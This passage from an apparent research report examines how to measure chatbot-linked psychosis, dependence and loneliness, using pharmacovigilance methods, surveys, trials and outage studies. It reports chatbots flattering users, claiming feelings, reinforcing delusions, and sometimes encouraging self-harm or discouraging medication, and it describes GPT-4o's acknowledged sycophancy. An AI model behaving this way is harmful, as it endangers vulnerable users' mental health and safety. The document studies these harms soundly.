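| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Intensive use (most waking hours, or repeated sessions of eight hours or overnight) | 14.7% | 31.1% |
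| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

People with a loss of insight don't recognize that something is wrong with their thinking, so it is hard for them to report. Isolation can also be hard to notice in oneself. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may feel that they have plenty of company, while a sister whose calls go unanswered can see that they have become isolated.

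Users knew more than relatives did about the conversations and about their own loss of control. The researchers coded use as compulsive if the person had trouble controlling it and either put it before other activities or carried on despite recognizing the harm. This is close to the definition of companion dependence. Users described compulsive use almost five times as often as relatives did. The bookkeeper's sister, for example, may know about the unreturned calls but not that the bookkeeper has deleted the app twice. A reporting scheme for dependence that collected reports only from families would miss much of the evidence.

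The differences between users' and relatives' accounts don't all come from who was reporting. The two sets of accounts mostly describe different people, and relatives may write only about the most serious cases. Relatives also answered a direct question about isolation and could select it from a list of harms, which probably raised their figure for it. Their form had no question about insight, so it is less likely to explain the difference there. To find out how much depends on who is reporting, researchers would need accounts of the same events from both the user and a relative.

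### Why 68% is not a rate

ChatGPT appeared in 126 of the 185 accounts (68%), Character.AI in 15 and Claude in 7. These counts don't show that ChatGPT is the most dangerous, because they don't account for how many people use each chatbot. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, makes the same point with two human painkillers. In 2024, a database received 727 reports about paracetamol and 10 about meloxicam, but far more people take paracetamol.

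Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, which would mean 0.14 reports per million users. If Character.AI had 20 million users, its 15 reports would be 0.75 per million, more than five times as many. Both rates would depend on people's willingness to report as well as on the harm itself. The form for relatives also listed ChatGPT, Character.AI and two other companion apps, while relatives reporting Claude or Gemini had to choose "Other" and type in the name.

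The dates need similar caution. Most people who gave a start date said the harm began between April and September 2025, around the time OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made it too sycophantic. But the form opened in August 2025, and people typically described about four months of symptoms, so many of the cases would have begun in those months even if the risk had never changed.

### What transcripts add to testimony

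People who describe a conversation from memory may have forgotten, or never noticed, who first suggested an idea. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led study of 19 people's logs, examined what the users and chatbots wrote. Some participants had responded to a survey and others came through the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how many people who report harm have had delusions.

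The team developed 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or dismissing evidence against a belief. A language model applied the codes to every message, with the three previous messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, the model's kappa with the majority view of three human raters was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans. Agreement varied widely between codes, and the model's kappa was only 0.08 for the code marking messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

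The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. But the study had no comparison group. The retired translator's chatbot might flatter him just as often, so these percentages don't show which behaviors lead to delusions.

Logs also preserve the order of events. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to declare their love. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A report that mentioned only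 the final belief would not show that it began with writing fiction.

Two researchers read every message that the language model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags but only 82 of the 133 violence flags. So 38% of the violence flags were wrong even among people selected for signs of delusion, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary conversations. When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

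Only one of the 90 second-hand accounts in the King's College study mentioned a chatbot encouraging harm. Relatives seldom see the messages, and a user who has lost insight may remember a dangerous reply as good advice. A transcript shows the reply even if neither of them noticed the danger. But like a company's logs, these transcripts came without diagnoses, and few participants gave their age. Because the Human Line Project helped both studies, some people may appear in both, and adding the 19 logs to the 185 accounts could count them twice.

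### Comparing reports when nobody knows the number of users

Drug safety researchers often lack a reliable count of the people who take a drug. They use disproportionality analysis to look for products with an unusually high share of one kind of report. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version using reports to the UK's medicines regulator. An invented example for chatbots might look like this:

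| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total | Share describing delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All other products | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 20% ÷ 5%, or 4. Delusions make up four times as large a share of the reports about product A as of the reports about its rivals.

Evans and colleagues called something a signal only if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if the product made no difference. If it made none, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. The invented table has a chi-squared of about 42, so it easily qualifies.

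Most signals do not reveal a new harm. When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Doctors already knew about 70% of these as side effects, and another 13% were probably due to the illness being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. With companion apps, it would also be hard to separate harms from the problems that led people to use them. Many people start using these apps because they are lonely, so reports of loneliness might reflect how users already felt more than any effect of the apps.

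Publicity can also change the ratio. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about delusions and product A, and 40 people then report earlier cases they had not reported before. Delusions would now make up 80 of 240 reports on product A, or 33%, and the ratio would rise to about 6.7 with no change in harm. If the story had instead covered every chatbot and doubled delusion reports for each, the ratio would have fallen to 3.5. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage, social media and lawsuits among the influences on reporting, along with duplicate reports.

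An analyst can check whether publicity caused a surge in reports by plotting cases by the date the harm began as well as the date of the report. If reports surge after a news story but the harms began at many different times over two years, publicity is the likely reason. A surge would be more worrying if most of the harms began in the month after a new model came out.

Unrelated complaints also affect the ratio. If 200 users of product A reported billing errors to the same database, delusions would fall to 10% of its reports and the ratio to 2, although just as many people had become ill. Those who run a database that accepts every kind of complaint should therefore group complaints by type before calculating a ratio.

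A very popular product can also hide a problem with a less popular one, an effect researchers call masking. Suppose 10 of the 100 reports about product B, one of the rivals in the table, describe delusions. Its ratio is only 1.2 when compared with all the other products, but 2.5 when product A is left out, which is enough to count as a signal. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug accounted for 51.3% of the reports, so the researchers repeated their analysis with a much broader comparison group. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the Human Line Project's accounts, so an analyst of chatbot reports would need to make a similar check.

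European drug regulators call the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", according to EMA's *Draft guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods*. The term is apt because the method detects unusual reporting, which may or may not come from unusual harm.

### When fifteen reports were enough

In July 1999, the CDC recommended that American doctors postpone using RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. The CDC had received only 15 reports of vaccinated infants who developed intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel folds into another (CDC, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*).

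The number of reports was not alarming in itself. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and counting one week after each dose gives about 28,800 infant-years. At the pre-vaccine rate, around 15 infants would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence, and the CDC had reports of only 12.

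The timing was much more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, whereas coincidental cases should be spread over the following months. Doctors may be quicker to suspect a vaccine when illness follows soon after it, so selective reporting could partly explain the clustering. But according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the reporting system had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years. Doctors had also probably failed to report many cases, about half by the CDC's later estimate.

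Investigators could quickly check the reports against other data. Among infants at a health care organization in Northern California, the rate of intussusception was 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. These figures came from a handful of cases, and the difference in California was not statistically significant. But rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so pausing vaccination would do little harm.

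Larger studies confirmed the link. Three to seven days after their first dose, vaccinated infants were 37 times more likely than other infants to develop intussusception. The CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation for the vaccine in October, according to the CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants.

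Reports of earlier cases kept arriving after the July announcement, and the total reached 112 by the end of the year. Medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them. A surge of reports after publicity can therefore consist mostly of real, previously unreported cases.

Chatbot harms rarely have such a clear pattern, and the CDC noted that harms that appear slowly or after a delay are harder to link to a vaccine. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be several reports of the same unusual behavior within days of an update. A single transcript can also reveal a fault without any statistics, as one did when ChatGPT discouraged a man with mania from taking an antipsychotic.

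### Asking people about their friends

A survey can supply the missing denominator by asking a known number of people about everyone close to them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried this in 2025. In *Open Thread 395*, he invited readers to take a survey without revealing its subject, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to respond than anyone else. The survey asked readers whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

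Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports 77 cases from 4,156 respondents. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in mind, which makes 623,400 people, or one case for every 8,100. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

This method gets a lot of information from a small survey. At the same rate of cases, asking those 4,156 people only about themselves would have found about half a case on average.

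The estimate assumes that each respondent thought about 150 people. If they thought about only 30, the rate would be one in 1,600. As a check, Alexander asked respondents how many people close to them were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. But people are much more likely to know a friend's name than to know that the friend has a delusion. Someone who is becoming ill may also withdraw until nobody counts them as a close friend. Both problems would make the estimate too low.

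Other problems push the estimate up. Only 66 of the descriptions were clear enough to classify, and six of those did not seem to involve psychosis. Of the remaining 60 people, 19 had a psychotic illness before they used the chatbot, 19 had other risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had developed odd ideas but otherwise seemed mostly normal. Only six had no known risk factors and now seemed fully psychotic. Counting only those six, Alexander estimated a stricter rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000.

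Alexander also acknowledges that the blog's readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and presents the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The strict rate is about 4% of the background rate of new psychotic disorders, so even if chatbots had caused all of those cases, the increase would take years to detect in regional health records.

A polling company could ask a random sample of the public the same questions every year. If one survey found 77 cases in the past year and the next found 115, the increase would be about 2.7 times its standard deviation. Also asking about psychosis unrelated to chatbots would help show whether respondents had become more willing to report mental illness.

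### What news-based databases can count

Several databases collect harms from news stories. They are useful for finding new types of harm and cases worth investigating, but journalists prefer dramatic events. A teenager's death may produce hundreds of articles, while no newspaper is likely to write about a bookkeeper who is late for work because of dependence on a companion chatbot. Such dependence will therefore look much rarer in these databases than it is.

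One entry can cover several people, so the number of entries isn't a count of people either. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that groups news articles into incidents. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth*, covers psychological distress and suicides among an unstated number of young Americans. An AI wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the entry counts as an incident. According to that explanation, chatbot use directly led to the harms, but a news article about several cases can't establish that.

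Reiter describes another collection, the AI Incident Database, as much larger than the Human Line Project's but less carefully edited. To count cases from either database, someone would need to check the original stories, list each affected person once and record who confirmed the details. Even then, a rise in the total could mean only that editors had become more interested in the subject.

### Could the Yellow Card scheme cover chatbots?

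Evans and colleagues took their data from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects for the medicines regulator, the MHRA. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a similar platform where chatbot users, teachers and therapists could report new cases. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme so that clinicians' reports reach the researchers and developers who can fix a model, and regulators can check that they have fixed it.

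Anyone can file a Yellow Card, but the scheme is for medicines and medical devices, according to the government's *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014). Some chatbots already fall within the rules, as *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* includes AI therapy chatbots among its examples of regulated products that could cause serious incidents.

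ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, but many people use it for their mental health. *AI and mental healthcare*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025), distinguishes general-purpose apps like ChatGPT from tools built for the National Health Service and from wellbeing apps, which face less regulation. The driver's brother might be able to report a therapy app but not the chatbot that helped write the codebook.

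The MHRA is looking for ideas about reporting harm from AI, mainly AI used as a medical device. Its *Patient safety essay competition* (2026) asks medical and pharmacy students how the Yellow Card scheme could identify risks from such AI. A commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026 and, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the government will respond separately.

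Extending the scheme would be quicker than building a new one, since doctors already know it and the MHRA has staff who investigate signals. But analysts would need to compare chatbots with one another. Reports about medicines rarely involve romantic delusions, so every chatbot would have a very high reporting ratio for them if the comparison group were medicines. The MHRA would also need developers to help identify which version a person used, because a chatbot can change overnight without the user knowing, whereas a pharmacy records which drug a patient received.

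### What a report form should ask

Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history" covering which chatbots a patient uses, how often and when, how attached they are, and what happens when they stop. Many of these questions would also suit a form for the public.

| Field | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The reporter's relationship to the user, and what they saw for themselves | Users and relatives notice different things |
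| Product, model version and settings, such as memory or a companion character | A fault may affect only one version |
| Dates of first use, first worrying change and worst point | Investigators can compare them with release dates and news coverage |
| What happened, in the reporter's own words, followed by a checklist | The account may reveal something unexpected, and the checklist makes cases comparable |
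| Hours, night use and failed attempts to stop | These help to separate dependence from heavy use |
| Prior mental illness, drug use, changes in medication and recent lost sleep | Any of these might explain the illness |
| Other chatbots used | The named product may not be the only one involved |
| Earlier reports of the same case | Several relatives, a doctor and a journalist may all report one person |
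| Permission to contact the reporter and to retrieve the transcript | Investigators can check the account against the conversation |

A missing or ambiguous question on a report form can distort the results. The Human Line Project's form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in only 8.9% of relatives' accounts, compared with 54.7% of users' accounts. They also coded relatives' accounts as describing a new mental illness at almost twice the rate of users' accounts. Someone who overlooked the missing question might conclude that chatbots were mainly harming people who had been well. The question "What is your gender?" was ambiguous, and some relatives may have given their own gender instead of the user's.

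Few people know which model version they were using. The Stanford researchers could not identify it for nine of their 19 participants, even with the logs. The company could usually look up the version from an approximate date and the account's email address, so the form should accept "don't know" and ask for those instead.

Permission to retrieve the transcript is harder to get, because a brother can't normally give it for another adult. The driver may refuse while he is ill and agree months later, by which time he or the company may have deleted the conversation. One solution is for the brother to report immediately and the company to keep the messages, unread, until the driver is well enough to decide.

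## How can one test whether the chatbot caused the harm?

If the delivery driver recovers and lets investigators read his messages, the transcript could show whether the chatbot reinforced his delusion, but not whether he would have become ill anyway. To answer that, researchers need to compare him with similar people who used chatbots differently, or compare different periods of his life.

### Explanations that look alike

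A survey might find that people who talk to chatbots a lot are lonelier or have more delusions than people who don't. Several explanations would fit this finding. In this table, an arrow means "causes".

| Explanation | Causal diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does harm | Chatbot use → delusion | The chatbot praises the driver's idea about traffic lights until he is sure of it |
| Lonely people seek out chatbots | Loneliness → chatbot use | The translator misses his wife, so he chats in the evenings |
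| Early psychosis increases use | Early psychosis → sleepless nights → chatbot use | The driver is already ill, and at 4 a.m. he has nobody else to talk to |
| Both have a shared cause | Chatbot use ← divorce → lost contact with family | The bookkeeper's divorce leaves her with empty evenings and also makes her avoid her sister |

Reverse causation means that the outcome drives the supposed cause, and confounding means that something else drives both. More than one explanation can be true of the same person. If early psychosis keeps someone up chatting all night and the chatbot then confirms their delusion, the illness and the chatbot use make each other worse. This may describe many of Vanderbilt's patients, since the chatbot mostly worsened symptoms they already had.

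*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) points out that earlier studies of companion apps could not rule out reverse causation or an unknown shared cause. Newer studies often have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research on Character.AI in which many people who confided in a chatbot felt lonelier. But people with few friends may be lonelier to begin with and more drawn to a companion. Researchers can compare users who have equally few friends, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

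Random assignment solves this problem because chance alone decides who uses which chatbot. Lonely people and people in the first weeks of an illness should then be about equally common in each group.

### What OpenAI and MIT learned from logs, a survey and a trial

The best-known study to combine company data with random assignment is a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes all three parts of the study.

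To analyze the logs, the researchers wrote 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name for the user. They ran these about 36 million times on more than 3 million conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and the one for pet names more than twice as often.

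Even among about 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, while a few triggered some of them in over half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, but for a minority it grew. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something in these people's lives was responsible.

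For the survey, 4,076 users answered a pop-up questionnaire on ChatGPT's website. The researchers could compare answers with classifier results for only about 400 of them. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations with signs of affection or seeking support. This suggests the classifiers detect something users would recognize in themselves, but it doesn't show what caused it.

The trial lasted 28 days, and participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked). That made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

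*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of the assigned version or task on any of the four outcomes. But the trial could have missed small effects. By the usual rule of thumb, comparing two versions with about 327 people each gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller difference after adjusting for people's starting scores.

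In every group, people who chose to chat for longer had worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues report that the heaviest users ended the trial with less contact with other people, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But the trial did not assign how long people chatted, so the extra use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have chatted more and felt worse because of the breakup, and adjusting for answers to a first-day questionnaire would not account for that.

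An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarize, found differences between the versions after adjusting for time spent. Voice users, for example, were less lonely and less dependent than text users. That adjustment can mislead, because the version may affect how long people chat. If an engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking, comparing only people who had talked for equally long would hide the harm. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the top tenth of users.

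On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also saw less of other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any rise during that week. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited completed the study. If some of the others left because the chatbot upset them, the results would make chatbot users look healthier than they are. A future trial could randomly assign people different daily time limits and include a group that doesn't use a chatbot.

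### Making a chatbot warmer on purpose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford randomly varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer and more likely to talk about "itself", and subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. This gave them five versions, from very cold to very warm.

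In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points out of 100 |
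| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Confounding is unlikely to explain these differences, because people were assigned a warm chatbot at random. The health results have narrow intervals, which rule out all but small average effects of warmth over four weeks. These results don't show that using a chatbot is harmless, since people in both groups used one.

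The warm versions became less appealing over time. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that a warm version produces one extra person with this profile for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

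This profile is much broader than companion dependence because it doesn't require loss of control or damage to the person's life. Sorting people by the direction of two noisy trends will also put some in every category by chance. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how common dependence is. The difference between the groups is more meaningful, since chance should affect each group equally.

People became most attached to moderately warm versions, not the warmest, and the researchers calculate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. A developer could run a similar trial before releasing a new model and learn within a month whether people become more attached to it than to the old one.

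### Why trials of loneliness disagree

In several trials, AI companions eased loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to one helped about as much as talking to a person. Talking to a companion also helped more than YouTube, video games or social media, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In another trial, described by PsyPost, researchers randomly divided 120 severely lonely students into two groups and found that regular conversations with Replika eased loneliness.

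Other trials found no benefit, or possible harm. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports that a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that chatting with a bot may leave people lonelier.

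Some of the disagreement may come from differences in when researchers ask people how they feel. Li, one of the researchers behind the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking with AI, but that this may not last. A chatbot's effect also depends on what it replaces. It may be better than an evening of YouTube and worse than an evening with a friend. The translator still sees his friends every Thursday, but the bookkeeper has stopped returning her sister's calls.

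An average can also hide a rare harm. If a companion made 98% of users slightly less lonely, by 0.1 standard deviations, and 2% much lonelier, by 2 standard deviations, average loneliness would still fall by 0.06 standard deviations. Trials should report both the average change and how many people in each group got much worse.

### Why trials can't settle the question of psychosis

A few hundred participants can be enough to detect a moderate effect on loneliness or attachment, because every participant can answer a questionnaire about it. Psychosis is much too rare for a sample of that size. At the background rate, even the 12,000 adults in the French experiment would be expected to have only about 0.25 new cases in four weeks.

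Suppose a chatbot doubled the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a trial would need about 18 cases in the group without the chatbot and 36 in the group with it. That would take nearly 900,000 people per group for four weeks, or about 67,000 per group for a year.

It would also be unethical to give people at high risk of psychosis a chatbot that researchers expect to confirm their delusions. Researchers could instead randomly give some users a version that challenges strange beliefs more often. They could measure an outcome more common than psychosis, such as a change over a month of use in how certain people are of an unusual belief.

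### Studying outcomes too rare for a trial

A company can turn a product launch into a very large experiment by staggering it. Suppose 10 million randomly chosen users get a new model a month before another 10 million. Each group would have about 222 new cases of psychotic disorder that month at the background rate, and researchers with access to everyone's diagnoses could detect a rise of about 24%. With 100 million users in each group, they could detect a rise of about 7.5%. The test assumes that harm appears before the second group gets the new model, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Morrin and colleagues report that the median length of chatbot use in the Human Line Project's accounts was 12 months, so a gap of one month may be much too short.

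If everyone gets the new model at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure the outcome repeatedly before and after the change, and fit a line:

expected outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change

Here, "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, b is the trend before the change, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend. This method assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time, which is often false for chatbots. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in April 2025, the same month OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. A jump in cases that month wouldn't show which change caused it. Comparing the trend with that of a similar product that didn't change can help rule out wider events, such as news coverage of chatbots in general.

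A self-controlled case series includes only people who became ill and compares each person's periods of heavy and light use. Stable differences between people, such as genes or childhood experiences, therefore can't explain the result. Suppose researchers follow 60 patients for the year in which their psychosis began, and each had three months of heavy chatbot use. If the timing were unrelated, about 15 of the illnesses would begin during heavy use. If 30 did, the rate during heavy use would be three times the rate at other times, because the other 30 would be spread over nine months instead of three.

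This method assumes that the developing illness doesn't change how much people chat, but early psychosis may well do so. If 10 of those 30 patients had their first symptoms before their heavy use began, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. Researchers should date the illness from its first symptoms, not from the diagnosis. They could also compare periods that the patient didn't choose, such as the months before and after the company changed the model, although this brings back the problem of other events happening at the same time.

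A case-control study compares people who became ill with similar people who didn't. Suppose 200 patients and 400 other chatbot users share their logs. A chatbot repeatedly confirmed improbable claims for 40 of the patients (20%) and 40 of the others (10%). The odds of this experience are 40 ÷ 160 among patients and 40 ÷ 360 among the others, so the odds ratio is 2.25. For a rare illness, that is close to the risk of illness among users who had this experience divided by the risk among those who didn't.

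The main weakness of this design is that consent to share logs may depend on what the logs contain. Suppose 10% of people in both groups had such conversations, but 80% of the patients who had them agreed to share their logs, compared with 40% of other patients. If consent in the comparison group didn't depend on what the logs contained, the odds ratio would be 2 even though the chatbot had no effect. Reverse causation is also a problem, since a person who is already delusional gives the chatbot more delusions to confirm. Researchers should use messages from before the first symptoms where they can, and report how many people in each group refused to share their logs.

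### When a companion disappears

Users don't choose when a company retires a model or a server fails, so researchers can use these events as a natural test of dependence. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of planned changes, covers 30 occasions on which a company altered or withdrew an AI companion, such as Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and the withdrawal of GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Nineteen of these had enough Reddit posts for an interrupted time series, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it.

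The researchers used automatic classifiers on about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the affected products. To adjust for wider events, they also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, though plausible values ranged from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

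Some changes removed something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. Do and colleagues estimate that changes of this kind would raise the odds of suicidal expression by about 46% if other changes left those odds unchanged. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations.

These results probably make the average change look more harmful than it was. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access completely or if they found evidence that users had reacted badly to it. The mix of people posting may also have changed. Suppose a community normally has 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 (2%) seem suicidal. If a shutdown prompts 500 more posts from people who rarely write, and 25 of those seem suicidal, the share rises to 3% even if none of the regular posters feels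 worse. The classifiers, which were trained on communities about depression and suicide, could also mistake a post about a companion's "death" for one about the user's own.

There is much less evidence on unplanned outages. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and describes both emotional attachment and practical reliance. But it is a qualitative study of a general chatbot, and no published study appears to have measured how users of companion apps react to unplanned outages.

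Distress after losing a chatbot could be annoyance, grief or withdrawal (the unpleasant symptoms that can follow stopping an addictive habit). Different things should relieve each one.

| Reaction | What the person misses | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Help with a task | Any tool that does the job |
| Grief | One particular companion | Time, or that companion's return |
| Withdrawal | The habit of chatting | Any similar chatbot, or several weeks without one |

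The available evidence is clearer for grief than for withdrawal. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users imagined losing various things. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that mourning is more than ordinary annoyance. But people do not always predict their feelings accurately.

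Posts about GPT-4o's removal show a similar pattern. In a study reported by The Decoder, 13% to 17% of them contained language of grief or attachment, and some users rejected moving to another service because their companion would no longer be the same. Someone with simple withdrawal should accept a substitute more readily. But after the Soulmate app closed, many users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, according to research that Do and colleagues review. They may have been trying to recover a lost friend, relieve a craving, or both.

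Researchers would get better evidence by asking a group of people who use companion chatbots a few questions every day, starting long before any outage. If the service then failed from 8 p.m. to midnight, they could compare people who usually chat in the evening with people who usually chat in the morning. They could also ask users whether they felt restless, whether another chatbot helped, and whether they had already been trying to cut down. One user might be irritated and read a novel, while another might spend four hours reloading the app.

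Even severe distress after a companion chatbot disappears wouldn't show that it had been harming its users, because people also grieve for spouses and dogs. If it had been harming them, some should sleep better and see more of their friends in the following months, but two weeks of Reddit posts can't show whether they did.

### Did GPT-4o cause the rise in cases?

According to Psychiatric News, 24 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers noted that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. In the Human Line Project's data, most of the 86 cases with a known start date began between April and September 2025. Both patterns could arise even if no model was more dangerous than any other.

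About 57% of the days in the Vanderbilt observation window came after GPT-4o's release, which explains part of the result. If cases had arrived at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release. A constant rate would produce 24 or more only about once in 800 times, so the rate probably rose.

Cases were about 4.5 times as frequent after the release as before it. With only four early cases, the true ratio could be from about 1.5 to 18. Growth in use might explain much of the increase. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and 900 million a year later, or 2.25 times as many. If the number of Vanderbilt patients using chatbots rose by that much and staff became twice as likely to record it, recorded cases would become 4.5 times as frequent even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

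GPT-4o's release date is also a poor marker for sycophancy. OpenAI did not acknowledge the excessively sycophantic update until eleven months later, and some of the patients may have used other chatbots.

The collection dates also matter in the Human Line data. People whose problems began long before the form opened may have moved on, while those whose problems began near the end of the study may not have recognized them yet. This invented example assumes a constant risk of one case per 100,000 users each quarter.

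| Quarter in which harm began | Users | New cases | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 300 million | 3,000 | 0.3% | 9 |
| January–March 2025 | 400 million | 4,000 | 0.4% | 16 |
| April–June 2025 | 500 million | 5,000 | 0.6% | 30 |
| July–September 2025 | 600 million | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| October–December 2025 | 800 million | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports fall in mid-2025, although the risk never changed and new cases peaked later.

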